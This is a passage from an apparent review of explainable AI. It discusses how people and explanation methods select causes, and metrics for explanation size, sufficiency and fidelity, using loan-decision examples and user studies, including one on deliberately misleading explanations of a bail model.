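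There is some evidence that Chockler and Halpern's measure describes how people judge responsibility. Gerstenberg and Lagnado had teams count triangles in pictures, then asked the players how responsible each member was for the team's win or loss. A version of the measure predicted the ratings better than two simpler models, one of which was based on how far off each player's count was. But Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions, and their formula doesn't include how normal a cause is. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that adds normality to the underlying definition of a cause.

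### Explaining as a form of conversation

Hilton argued that the criteria for picking causes can't be the whole story, because people explain things to somebody. They first work out why an event happened and then try to close a gap in another person's knowledge. The second step is a conversation and follows the rules of conversation, which the philosopher Paul Grice had set out as four groups of maxims:

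- quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for;
- quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more;
- relation: be relevant;
- manner: be clear, which includes avoiding ambiguity and being brief.

Selectivity and unambiguity both have a basis in Grice's maxims of conversation. The maxims of quantity and relation require an explanation to be selective, and the maxim of manner requires it to be unambiguous.

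The maxim of quantity also requires speakers to say enough, and the lender's first letter to Daniel did not. Listeners generally assume that speakers follow the maxims, so they draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. When the lender truthfully gave low income as the reason, Daniel could reasonably draw the false conclusion that nothing else stood in his way.

How much information is enough depends on what the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave people a police report about George, a boy charged with assault after a school fight. Participants then explained the assault to someone they believed knew about George's character, the circumstances of the fight, or neither. They tended to select an abnormal factor that they thought the listener didn't know about, so they explained the assault differently to different listeners.

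*Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025) tested 284 people in situations where they couldn't observe some of the causes and had to infer them from the outcome. Participants cited these unobserved causes more often than a model combining existing theories had predicted. They may have wanted to share what they had worked out, since it would help a listener more than a fact anyone could see.

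By this standard, telling Maria that she has paid late three times would be of little use, since she already knows that. She may not know that the bank's model counts the late payments against her, or that fixing them won't be enough.

Irrelevant information can waste people's time and also dilute the effect of relevant information on their judgments. Tetlock and Boettger told people that a student named David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. Some participants also received irrelevant facts about him. Compared with participants who knew only the hours, they predicted better grades when David studied 3 hours and worse grades when he studied 31.

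In a follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the facts about David had been picked at random, and the dilution disappeared. People apparently let irrelevant facts influence them because they assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning those facts. Miller concludes that AI systems that display long chains of causes risk diluting the crucial ones. The follow-up suggests that a warning might also help. For example, a bank that has to list forty factors could say that most of them hardly mattered. However, Tetlock and colleagues didn't test explanations of this kind.

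### The appeal of a single cause

Several experiments have tested whether people prefer explanations with fewer causes. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. Participants rated pregnancy, which explains all three, as a better explanation than a combination of mononucleosis, a lack of exercise and a stomach virus.

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, objected that pregnancy was probably the more likely explanation as well as the simpler one, since three separate conditions seldom occur together. To separate simplicity from probability, she invented diseases on an alien planet. One disease caused both of a patient's symptoms, while two others caused one symptom each. When participants didn't know how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

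Lombrozo then told participants how common each disease was. Suppose 50 of the planet's 750 aliens have the first disease and 250 have each of the other two. If those two occur independently, about 83 aliens have both, so two diseases are the more likely explanation. In such cases, many people still chose the single disease and switched only when the evidence for two was disproportionately strong. Information that left no doubt that the combination was more probable could overcome this preference. People who chose an unlikely single disease also tended to overestimate how common it was.

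Part of the reason may be that people overlook absent causes. *Human Mind Prefers Simple Explanations Over Complex Truths* (Neuroscience News, 2025) describes a 2025 study in which Vrantsidis and Lombrozo had 982 people compare explanations such as "disease A, and neither B nor C" with "B and C, and not A". People tended to ignore the second half of each explanation. If B and C are common, a patient is unlikely to have neither, and people who overlook this will overrate the explanation with A alone. They made the mistake less often when the scenario drew their attention to the absent causes.

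People don't always prefer simpler explanations. In a study of 544 adults, *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* found that this preference was strongest when people chose between one cause and two causes to explain two independent effects. It was modest when two causes jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed under a third causal structure. Leddo and colleagues found that people judged "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" a likelier explanation for his going to a restaurant than either half alone, even though two things can't be more likely to be true together than either is on its own.

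These experiments are weaker evidence for selectivity than they appear. Lombrozo's participants had to work out which diseases the alien had, whereas an explainer who selects already knows the causes and decides which to mention. The participants preferred explanations with fewer causes, which sometimes led them to a less probable answer. For AI, the results are mainly a warning that readers will easily believe an explanation with a single cause, even if it is wrong.

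### Should AI systems select causes as people do?

Miller gives several reasons for applying these findings to AI. People attribute human-like traits to artificial agents, so they will probably expect the kind of explanation people give each other. Most lay users can't interpret a complete causal chain, however well a system presents it, and the less relevant parts may dilute the rest. He also thinks that AI researchers are poor judges of what lay users find helpful, and that without the social sciences they can rely only on their own intuitions.

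These reasons make the step plausible, but they don't show that people learn more from explanations that follow human habits. Navarre, Konuk and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*. They asked 298 people to work out the hidden rule of a game in which a player draws a ball from each of four urns, A to D. The player won with colored balls from both A and D, or with a colored ball from C. All participants saw the same ten rounds and then predicted the result of all 16 possible draws. One group got no explanations. A second group got an explanation of each win or loss that named the cause people would be expected to select. A third group got explanations that named other true causes.

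| Explanation of each round | Average correct predictions (of 16) |
|---|---|
| The cause that people would select | 12.76 |
| None | 11.93 |
| Other true causes | 11.01 |

The less apt explanations were true but left people worse off than no explanation, which is good evidence that the choice of causes matters as well as their truth. The right selection had only a modest benefit. Many people who received it settled on the rule "C wins", which gets 14 of the 16 draws right but misses the role of A and D. The experiment also had no group that always received every cause, so it can't show that selective explanations are better than complete ones. Kulesza and others did vary completeness, and concluded that it mattered more than soundness for users' understanding of a music recommender.

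A more basic objection is that human selection is biased, as Miller himself says. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine that they were relatives of Mr. Jones and to complete a sentence that began "If only". Participants mostly changed something unusual he had done, such as taking a different route home. Those who imagined being relatives of the truck driver, a teenager on drugs, more often changed something the driver had done. Icard and colleagues cite a study in which people with opposing moral views on abortion and euthanasia reached opposing conclusions about who had caused what. A bank that selected causes this way might always cite the applicant's behavior rather than its own cut-offs.

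Some of what looks like bias may have a purpose. Billy's ratings went down when he broke a rule and one person's action was enough to produce the outcome, which suggests that people weren't simply blaming rule-breakers. Icard and colleagues still allow for some motivated thinking, because rule-breaking raised the ratings less in the one scenario with a good outcome. Quillien and Lucas argue that selection helps people find causes that would produce the same effect in other circumstances. For example, oxygen is a poor explanation for a forest fire because it is usually present without one, while a lightning strike is more useful for predicting and preventing fires.

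It seems reasonable for AI explanations to adopt only some of these habits. Answering the reader's question and leaving out irrelevant facts and what she already knows all help her learn something true. Preferring a single cause may only make an explanation more satisfying. Miller goes too far when he suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way. That would sacrifice fidelity for persuasion, and readers would have no way to notice.

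Useful habits for choosing causes can still produce a poor explanation for a particular reader. If low incomes are more common than high debts among the lender's applicants, both Icard and colleagues' model and Quillien and Lucas's predict that people would cite Daniel's income, which is the explanation that misled him. A letter that cites both his income and his debts need not seem unnatural, since *Plural causes* reports that people can also select a combination of events as the main cause.

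## How do explanation methods select, and how is selectivity measured?

People choose which causes to mention partly by what was unusual, what somebody intended and what the listener doesn't yet know. Most explanation methods use none of this information. They score the possible causes and keep the highest-scoring ones, and the designer decides how many.

### Shortening an explanation

The simplest way to shorten a feature attribution is to compute all the scores and show only the k largest. With k = 2, Maria's chart would keep the debt ratio (−0.22) and the late payments (−0.16), which make up nearly all of the −0.40 between her score and the typical applicant's. But a fixed k doesn't suit everyone. Her brother's only problem is his debt, so his second bar would have a height of zero. A designer can instead keep adding features until they account for a set share of the total, such as 90%.

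LIME explains a model's output for a case with a linear model that uses at most K features, where the user sets K. It makes many altered versions of the case, gets the explained model's output for each, and fits the linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to versions close to the original case.

A sparsity penalty lets the number of features vary from case to case. The method looks for the weights w that minimize

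error in imitating the model + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Every unit of weight adds λ to the penalty, so a feature keeps a weight above zero only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. A simple decision might end up with two features and a complicated one with six. When two features carry nearly the same information, such as late payments over two years and over three, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and small quirks in the data can determine which. The explanation is then short, but one that used the other feature would be equally good.

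Anchors selects conditions for a rule instead of scores. It looks for a set of conditions A that meets a minimum precision τ, often 95%:

P(the model gives the same output | a case meets A) ≥ τ

It selects the rule that covers the most cases among those that pass. Suppose the bank refuses 97% of applicants with a debt ratio above 40% and accepts the rest because they have very high incomes. "Debt ratio above 40%" is then an anchor for Maria's refusal. Unlike a sufficient reason, an anchor may have a few exceptions, so it can be shorter. But the search stops adding conditions once a rule is precise enough, so an anchor that contains Maria's debt ratio will leave out her late payments.

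### Selecting against a foil

These methods would give Maria the same causes whether she asked why the bank refused her or why she did worse than her brother. Contrastive methods keep only the causes that distinguish the outcome from the foil.

Counterfactual explanations are selective by definition, since they contain only the changes that would produce the other outcome. Most methods also try to keep these changes minimal, which Dembinsky and colleagues point out can mean changing few features (sparsity) or keeping the new case close to the original (proximity). These goals can conflict. If an applicant could get a loan through either a large raise or small improvements in income, debt and savings, the raise changes fewer features, but the small improvements may be closer to her present situation.

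Feature attribution can be contrastive too. If a classifier gives each class its own score, one can explain the difference between two classes:

contrastive score of a feature = its score for the outcome − its score for the foil

In Miller's arthropod classifier, for example, if having six legs raises the scores for "fly" and "beetle" equally, that feature gets a contrastive score of zero and the explanation omits it.

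The bank's model has only one output, but the foil can be another person. With her brother as the baseline, Maria's scores are 0 for the debt ratio, −0.04 for the late payments, −0.04 for the young accounts and +0.02 for her income. They add up to −0.06, the difference between her output of 0.40 and his of 0.46. The debt ratio drops out of the explanation even without a limit on the number of features. But someone has to specify the foil, and if Maria differed from her brother in forty ways, the bank would still have to shorten the list.

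### Learning from people what is relevant

*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lets people decide which features count as relevant. Participants mark features in a small sample of cases. A second model learns from their marks to predict which features a reader would want to see in new cases, and the system emphasizes those features in an ordinary attribution.

Readers want different features for different purposes, and Lai and colleagues distinguish three criteria for selecting them. *Relevance* favors features that matter to the reader's task. For an auditor looking for bias, these might be race, gender and anything correlated with them, such as zip code. *Abnormality* favors features that would surprise the reader, which helps an engineer find out why a model makes mistakes. *Changeability* favors features the reader can change. For Maria, it would put her debts ahead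 of the age of her accounts.

Lai and colleagues tested only relevance, with a model that classified movie reviews as positive or negative. They trained it on just 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it was right about 85% of the time. LIME selected the ten most important words in each review. The system then grayed out the ones people would probably consider irrelevant, often words like "this" and "movie".

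In the first experiment, 118 people judged 20 reviews with the model's help. The model was wrong about half of them. Some participants saw ordinary explanations, while the others saw selective explanations based on their own earlier input. The selective explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. One reason may be the quality of the input. People who thought of relevant words themselves gave 11 on average, mostly positive ones, and their systems often grayed out useful words such as "best". People who instead reviewed the model's highlights approved 52.

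The second experiment, with 161 people, used the majority opinion of earlier participants and gave some of the new participants randomly chosen reviews. For them, the selective explanations made a clear difference:

| | Ordinary explanations | Selective explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews judged correctly | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement with the model when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Agreement with the model when it was right | about 94% | about 95% |

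The last row follows from the other two because the model was right on half the reviews. Nearly all of the benefit came from people rejecting the model's mistakes. But other participants judged the 20 reviews from the first experiment, and for them selective explanations again brought no improvement. Lai and colleagues attribute this to that sample, since people's mistakes were concentrated on two of its reviews. This is plausible, but it means that the benefit depends on which cases people judge.

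The experiment measured how well people judged reviews, not how well they understood the model. When the model was wrong, graying out words raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 36% to 44%. This made the display a better guide to the review, but it could also obscure why the model was wrong. If the model called a positive review negative because of the word "this", graying out "this" would play down the cause of the error, which an engineer would most need to see. Participants with selective explanations felt that they understood the model better, but the experiment didn't test whether they could predict what it would do.

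### Measuring size

Most attempts to quantify selectivity measure how small an explanation is. Dembinsky and colleagues found 51 sources that proposed a measure of size, and only two of their 41 groups of metrics had more sources. Researchers count the rules in an explanation or the conditions in each rule, and they measure the depth of a decision tree or count its branches. They can also count the words or sentences in a text explanation. "Because of your credit history" has only five words, but the word count doesn't show how many causes the phrase might refer to.

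Feature attribution allows more precise measures of selectivity. Suppose another lender's model calculates an applicant's risk by adding scores for five possible problems: 0.50 for high debt, 0.25 for late payments, 0.15 for a low income, 0.05 for a short time in the job and 0.05 for young accounts. An applicant with all five has a risk of 1.00, and a correct attribution gives each problem the score it added.

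The simplest measure is the number of features with a nonzero score, which is five here. It counts a score of 0.05 the same as one of 0.50. It also reveals little about methods that limit the number of features, since LIME with K = 5 returns at most five.

Entropy takes the sizes of the scores into account. We first divide each score's absolute value by the total, so that the results p₁ to pₙ add up to 1, and then compute

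entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Entropy is 0 if one feature has the whole score and reaches its maximum, ln n, if all n features have equal scores. The lender's five scores have an entropy of 1.28 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the maximum is ln 5 ≈ 1.61. About 3.6 equally important features would have the same entropy, because e^1.28 ≈ 3.6.

The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, runs in the opposite direction. With the scores sorted from smallest to largest,

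Gini index = (1/n) × Σᵢ (2i − n − 1) pᵢ

Equal scores give an index of 0, and a single non-zero score among five gives 0.80. For this lender the index is (−4 × 0.05 − 2 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.50) / 5 = 0.44. The top two features account for 75% of the total, which a chart reader may find easier to understand than the index.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, propose a measure that also involves the model. Effective complexity is the number of top-ranked features one has to know to predict the output well enough. We fix the top k features at their real values, let all the others vary as they do among applicants, and find the smallest k for which

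expected error in the output < ε

where ε is a tolerance that the user chooses. Suppose that each of the five problems affects 20% of applicants. If we know only about the applicant's debt and late payments, the other three problems contribute an average of 0.05 (20% of 0.25) instead of 0.25, so the expected error is 0.20. If we also know about her income, the error falls to 0.08. With a tolerance of 0.10, the effective complexity is therefore 3. The measure ignores features that have an effect too small to matter, which a simple count cannot do.

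Using coarser features, rather than fewer, can also simplify an explanation. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez applied LIME to a decision tree that identified which of twelve copyists had written a passage of a medieval Bible. When they replaced exact measurements with ranges, the mutual information between the original and simplified features (how much one reveals about the other) fell from 8.80 to 0.92. For comparison, they overwrote three random features with a meaningless value. In the case they examined, this made LIME misjudge whether some evidence supported or opposed the prediction, yet its linear model fit the tree's output better than it did with the original data. Neither simplicity nor a good fit therefore guarantees that an explanation gives the right causes.

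### Checking the choice of causes

The lender's five scores show why size is not enough. Suppose a faulty method assigns them in reverse order, so that young accounts get 0.50, the short time in the job 0.25, and high debt 0.05. The explanation would then highlight the two least important problems.

| Measure | Correct scores | Same scores in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a non-zero score | 5 | 5 |
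| Share of the top two | 75% | 75% |
| Entropy | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Gini index | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Effective complexity (tolerance 0.10) | 3 | 5 |
| Risk if we keep only the top two | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Risk if we remove the top two | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The first four measures, which measure parsimony, don't change because they depend on the scores and not on which features have them. Effective complexity rises to 5, since we have to include every feature to be sure of knowing the debt. Although its name suggests only size, effective complexity also partly measures fidelity.

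The last two rows are the basis of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two measures that gave opposite verdicts on an explanation of Maria's refusal that cited only her debt ratio. For a set S of selected features:

sufficiency gap = original output − output with only S kept

comprehensiveness = original output − output with S removed

A good selection has a small sufficiency gap and high comprehensiveness. The correct top two have a gap of 0.25 and a comprehensiveness of 0.75, while the wrong two have a gap of 0.90 and a comprehensiveness of 0.10. Maria's debt ratio and late payments together pass both tests. If we keep only those two, her score is 0.42, close to the real 0.40, and if we set both to typical values, it rises to 0.78.

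Dembinsky and colleagues found 75 sources that proposed tests of this kind. Many of the tests remove features one at a time and record the output after each step. Starting with the most relevant features checks whether the top-ranked ones matter, and starting with the least relevant features checks whether the explanation has missed anything important. Researchers often compare the result with that of a random ranking, because few of these measures have an agreed threshold for a good score.

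Researchers also compare the features an explanation selects with those that people select. In 69 of the sources that Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed, they used human annotations for this, such as words that annotators had marked as the reason for a label. For example, if an explanation picks debt and late payments while people pick debt and income, precision is 1/2 because people also picked one of the explanation's two features. Recall is 1/2 because the explanation includes one of the people's two features, and intersection over union is 1/3 because the two sets share one of three distinct features.

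Agreement with people's choices measures an explanation's plausibility, which can conflict with its fidelity to the model. If a model relies on something absurd, a faithful explanation will get a low score. Conversely, a heat map that always highlights the center of a photograph can score well without any information about the model, because the object usually appears there. Annotation also differs from selection as Miller describes it, because annotators usually mark the evidence for a label without a foil or a list of the actual causes of the model's output. A closer test would give people all the true causes and a specific question, then ask which causes they would mention.

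### Unnatural inputs

A well-known fault of removal tests is that when the output changes, the tester can't tell whether the cause was the loss of the feature or the strange input that removing it created. A model usually can't process an application with a blank debt ratio, so the tester has to fill in something else, and the result may be unlike anything in the training data. Setting the age of Maria's accounts to zero, for example, describes an applicant who has only just opened her accounts but has paid late three times in the past two years. Similarly, deleting words from a review can leave text that nobody would write, and covering part of a photograph with a gray square adds a new object to the image.

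The choice of filler affects the result. Dembinsky and colleagues list zeros, averages, random noise, blurring, and values from similar cases or from cases with the opposite outcome. Realistic values reduce the problem, but they may let the model predict the missing feature from the others. Some researchers divide the change in the output by the size of the change in the input, so that drastic alterations count for less.

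Hooker and others proposed a more thorough solution called ROAR (Remove and Retrain). It deletes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much worse the new model performs. The altered inputs are no longer unusual for the model, because it was trained on inputs like them. But it is a different model from the one being explained, and it may have learned to use substitutes for the missing features. ROAR also averages over many cases, so it can help a researcher choose between explanation methods, but the bank can't use it to check whether Maria's letter gives the right causes. Rawal and colleagues' AXE measure avoids artificial inputs by using only real cases.

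### Other meanings of "selective"

One of these removal tests is called "explanation selectivity". *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2018) uses the term for how fast the model's output falls as one removes the features, most relevant first. A faster fall means a more selective explanation. For the lender with five features, the correct ranking lowers the risk from 1.00 to 0.50, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 and finally 0. With the ranking reversed, the risk is still 0.75 after three removals.

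Selectivity in this sense tests fidelity. A chart that lists all forty factors behind a decision can get the best possible score if it ranks them correctly, even though it leaves none out. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) reports that other researchers have adopted the term, especially for brain scans. *Explainable Deep CNNs for MRI-Based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2020) measures selectivity with two heat maps. One shows how much the output changes when the method replaces a single patch of the scan, and the other shows how much it changes when the method replaces everything except that patch. A strongly negative correlation between the maps counts as high selectivity, because the output should change a lot when an important patch is replaced and only a little when that patch is all that remains. The number of highlighted patches does not affect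 this measure either.

"Selective explanations" has a second meaning. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) shares its main title with Lai and colleagues' paper but addresses a different problem, the amount of computation needed for Shapley values. Exact values for d features require 2^d runs of the model, or more than a million for 20 features. Sampling 12 random orders of those 20 features takes only 241 runs. A second model trained to predict the scores directly needs even less computation, but its predictions are sometimes poor. In one example, it missed the words "not amazing" in a negative restaurant review.

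Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore select which cases need more computation, rather than which causes to include in an explanation. They estimate how unreliable a low-compute explanation is for each case, for instance by training several predictors and checking how much their scores vary. The cases where it seems least reliable get a second kind of explanation, which takes more computation and combines the low-compute scores with sampled ones. The user sets the share of cases that get only the low-compute explanation. Both kinds of explanation include a score for every feature.

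### Relevance to the question

Of the 41 groups of metrics in Dembinsky and colleagues' review, five measure parsimony:

- the size of the explanation (51 sources);
- how little a counterfactual changes (25);
- how much rules overlap (5);
- whether the highlighted part of an image or time series is compact and smooth (2);
- how much detail the explanation's features keep from the input (1).

None of the groups of metrics in Dembinsky and colleagues' framework measures whether an explanation answers the reader's question. An earlier framework by Nauta and colleagues included context, meaning how relevant an explanation is to a particular user. Dembinsky and colleagues leave context out because they think plausibility covers most of it and the rest is too subjective to measure automatically. They also warn that automatic measures of parsimony can't replace tests of whether an explanation helps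 people.

Some groups come close to measuring selectivity. Output contrastivity, with five sources, checks whether the explanation changes when one asks about a different class, but not whether it changes in the right way. Actionability, with seven sources, checks whether a counterfactual suggests only feasible changes. Advice to become younger would fail this check, but a counterfactual that doesn't address the reader's question could still pass.

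Relevance can sometimes be tested objectively. Once a reader has specified a foil, a removal test can replace the selected features with the foil's values. If Maria asks why the bank refused her, we use a typical applicant's values, but if she asks why she did worse than her brother, we use his.

| Selected causes | Maria's score with typical values | Maria's score with her brother's values |
|---|---|---|
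| Debt ratio and late payments | 0.40 → 0.78 | 0.40 → 0.44 |
| Late payments and young accounts | 0.40 → 0.48 | 0.40 → 0.48 |

The first pair would have gotten Maria the loan but doesn't bring her up to her brother's 0.46. The second pair takes her past him but leaves her well short of the 0.60 she needs. Both explanations contain two causes, so counting features can't distinguish them, but the test identifies the right one for each question. The test works only if somebody knows the foil, and it doesn't account for what Maria already knows, so someone still has to ask her about both.

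## What does a short explanation lose in completeness and fidelity?

When Maria asks why the bank refused her, her debt ratio and late payments are the right causes to give. But an explanation with only those two leaves out her income and how new her accounts are, so she couldn't use it to work out her score. An explanation can be fully selective and fully complete only if there are no other causes to leave out. Few models are simple enough for that, but Daniel's lender looks at just two facts, and both mattered, so a letter stating that either one alone was enough is both selective and complete.

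### True but partial

Selectivity only sometimes conflicts with soundness. A list of true causes stays true when it is shortened, but a rule can become false when it loses a condition, because it then covers more cases. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 40% unless their income is very high. Without the exception, the rule is false. Describing a simpler model than the real one can also make an explanation false. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) count this as a loss of soundness in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, a study of explanations for a music recommender.

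Whether a list is sound can also depend on the wording around it. "These two facts mattered most" is true of Maria's debts and late payments, but "our model considered only these two facts" is false. Without such wording, readers have to guess how much is missing. Daniel mistook one true reason for the full explanation. The participants in the music study made the opposite mistake. They all had a complete list of the information the recommender used, but each at some point assumed that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice.

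### A model that no short list can explain

How much a short list loses depends on the model, and in the worst case it loses everything. Imagine a hallway light with ten switches, where flipping any switch turns the light on if it was off and off if it was on. The light is off when all the switches are down, so it is on whenever an odd number of them are up. Mathematicians call this function the parity of ten binary features. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the others,

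P(the light is on | the positions of any nine switches) = 1/2

because the tenth switch always decides. Someone who knows nine positions can predict the light no better than someone who knows none.

A chart of feature scores would hide this. If we count "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, the average output is ½. When the light is on, the ten Shapley values must add up to the remaining ½, and since the switches all play the same role, each gets 0.05. A designer who keeps features until they account for 90% of the total would show nine switches, whose positions give no information about whether the light is on.

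Some other forms of explanation do better than a list of features. "The light is on when an odd number of switches are up" is a short sentence that explains the model completely. Someone who asks what would have turned the light off needs to hear about only one switch, although there are ten equally good answers. If-then rules would be far too long, because covering every case in which the light is on would take 512 rules with ten conditions each.

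### Plotting fidelity against length

In other models, a few features determine the outcome in nearly every case. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with high debt, a low income or any of eight rare problems, such as a recent bankruptcy. High debt affects 30% of applicants, low income 20% and each rare problem 1%, and the problems occur independently. An explanation lists some of these problems, starting with the most common. A reader predicts a refusal for anyone who has a problem on the list and a loan for everyone else.

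| Features in the list | Correct predictions, ten switches | Correct predictions, lender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 50% | 82% |
| 2 | 50% | 96% |
| 5 | 50% | 97% |
| 9 | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

An analyst can see how well short explanations work for a model by plotting these percentages against the length of the list. If the curve rises steeply and then levels off, a short list is nearly as good as a complete one, and the point where it levels off is a natural length. The lender's curve levels off after two problems, since the other eight together add only 4 percentage points. No shorter list is useful if the curve stays flat until the last feature. For sets of rules, the length is the number of rules or conditions, and BETA's agreement of about 85% with the depression network is one point on such a curve.

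The curve shows an average, and the errors can all fall on the same people. With the two-item list, every wrong prediction is about someone the lender refused only because of a rare problem. An applicant with a recent bankruptcy would read the list, expect a loan and not learn why she was refused.

The curve also depends on how well the explanation method ranks the features. A slow rise may mean that the model uses many features, or that the method ranked the important ones too low. With ten features, a computer can test all 1,024 possible lists to determine which is the case.

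For a single decision, the curve can show the model's output instead of the share of correct predictions. Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, describe sufficiency and comprehensiveness as functions of the proportion of top-ranked features that one keeps or removes. This gives two curves for Maria, whose real score is 0.40:

| Features in the list | Score if only these keep Maria's values | Score if these become typical |
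|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Debt ratio | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Debt ratio, late payments | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Debt ratio, late payments, young accounts | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| All four | 0.40 | 0.80 |

A bank that plotted only the first curve might mistakenly decide to mention just the debt, because that curve nearly levels off after one feature. The second curve doesn't pass the 0.60 she needs until the second feature. Chen and colleagues note that some researchers average such measures over all lengths to avoid choosing one. The average doesn't help someone decide how long an explanation should be, because it hides where the curve levels off.

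### The music recommender

A curve can show how much information a short explanation loses, but not whether people would have used that information. Kulesza and colleagues tested this with a two-step recommender. It first finds the 15 people whose taste is most similar to the user's, out of about 200,000 listeners on the music site Last.fm, and picks artists they like. Then 100 decision trees vote on which of those artists' songs to recommend.

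The 17 participants, none of whom had a background in computer science, listened to up to eight recommended songs. They had explanations on paper and said after each song why they thought the system had chosen it. Each participant got one of four versions:

| Soundness | Completeness | People | Explanation of the song choice | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4 | A sample of the real trees | 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence, an overview of the whole process |
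| Medium | Medium | 5 | One tree that imitates all 100 | 10 similar listeners, the system's confidence |
| High | Low | 4 | A sample of the real trees | 5 similar listeners |
| Low | High | 4 | A single feature, such as loudness | 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence, an overview of the whole process |

People with the fullest version had three of the four highest scores for understanding, while most of those with the medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest version to overload people and the medium one to work best.

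Completeness seemed to help more than soundness. People in the two groups with high completeness mentioned more features that the recommender used (an average of 5.5, compared with 4.3 in the other groups) and fewer that it didn't use (4.6 compared with 6.3). People who got high soundness without completeness had some of the worst scores, perhaps because they paid so much attention to the complicated trees that they ignored everything else.

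Soundness mattered more for trust. The three lowest trust ratings came from people with the least sound version. One of them couldn't understand why loudness kept coming up in the explanations. People with this version rightly thought the explanations were inaccurate, but wrongly believed that a lot was missing. Most people with the fullest version trusted it highly.

With four or five people per group, the study can only suggest what might be true, and Kulesza and colleagues present it as qualitative. Their measure of understanding also favored completeness, because it counted correct and incorrect statements about the whole system, and two of the four groups never saw the overview. No group got the kind of explanation that Kulesza and colleagues criticize most, one low in both soundness and completeness, like the single sentence that the music service Pandora gave its users.

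*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) draws on this earlier work to advise designers to be sound and complete, but not to overwhelm the user. The last two principles seem to conflict, since a complete explanation of a model with 10,000 features would overwhelm anyone. Kulesza and colleagues solved this by shrinking the model. Their email program, which sorted messages about hockey and baseball, did no better in tests with 50 words as features than with 10, so they let it use only 10 and showed users all of them.

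In one experiment, 77 people used a program that sorted messages. Forty of them saw the program's explanations and could correct it by adding, removing or reweighting words. The other 37 could only correct it by labelling messages with the right category. The first group scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked, although they could see a list of its important words during the test. Their programs also sorted messages more accurately, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.85 compared with 0.77.

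But a small model can be less accurate. People in the second group labeled 182 messages on average, and when the researchers later let the program use every word in those messages, its score rose from 0.77 to 0.94. The comparison doesn't show that complete explanations are better than short ones, because the second group had no explanations.

### Other experiments on length

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports a 2018 experiment in which Narayanan and others found that larger explanations made 100 participants slower and less satisfied. People may still think longer explanations are worth the effort. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) compared summaries with detailed descriptions of the data behind an AI system. Their 32 participants found the detailed versions more demanding but preferred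 them, and felt that they understood the system better. They also considered the system fairer and more trustworthy, which is a good result only if the system is in fact fair and trustworthy.

A more compact format doesn't have to reduce understanding. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of a language model's recommendations on very small screens. Explanations that people could take in at a glance were not significantly worse for understanding than ordinary text, and both were better than no explanation.

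What an explanation covers may matter more than its length. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactuals that give a single value that would have changed the outcome, such as a debt ratio of 25%, with counterfactuals that give a range, such as any debt ratio below 30%. Only the ranges significantly improved understanding and trust compared with no explanation. This doesn't prove that ranges are better than single values, because the difference between them may not be significant, but it is plausible, since a range is hardly longer and covers many more cases.

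### Leaving out what readers would object to

Nobody in these experiments was trying to hide anything, but Lakkaraju and Bastani tested what happens when someone deliberately leaves out the causes that readers would object to. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

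The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored missed court dates and jail terms. They showed 41 of the students either the model's own rules or one of three explanations in the same format, and asked them whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
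|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the welcome facts | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Leaving out race and gender accounted for most of the difference. Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

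All three explanations agreed with the model in at least 97% of cases, so this measure of fidelity did not reveal the problem. The rules could match the model so closely without using race and gender because other facts about the defendants correlate with them. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can agree with a model in every case without mentioning the feature the model uses, if another feature always carries the same information. Such an explanation gives a false reason for the model's decisions.

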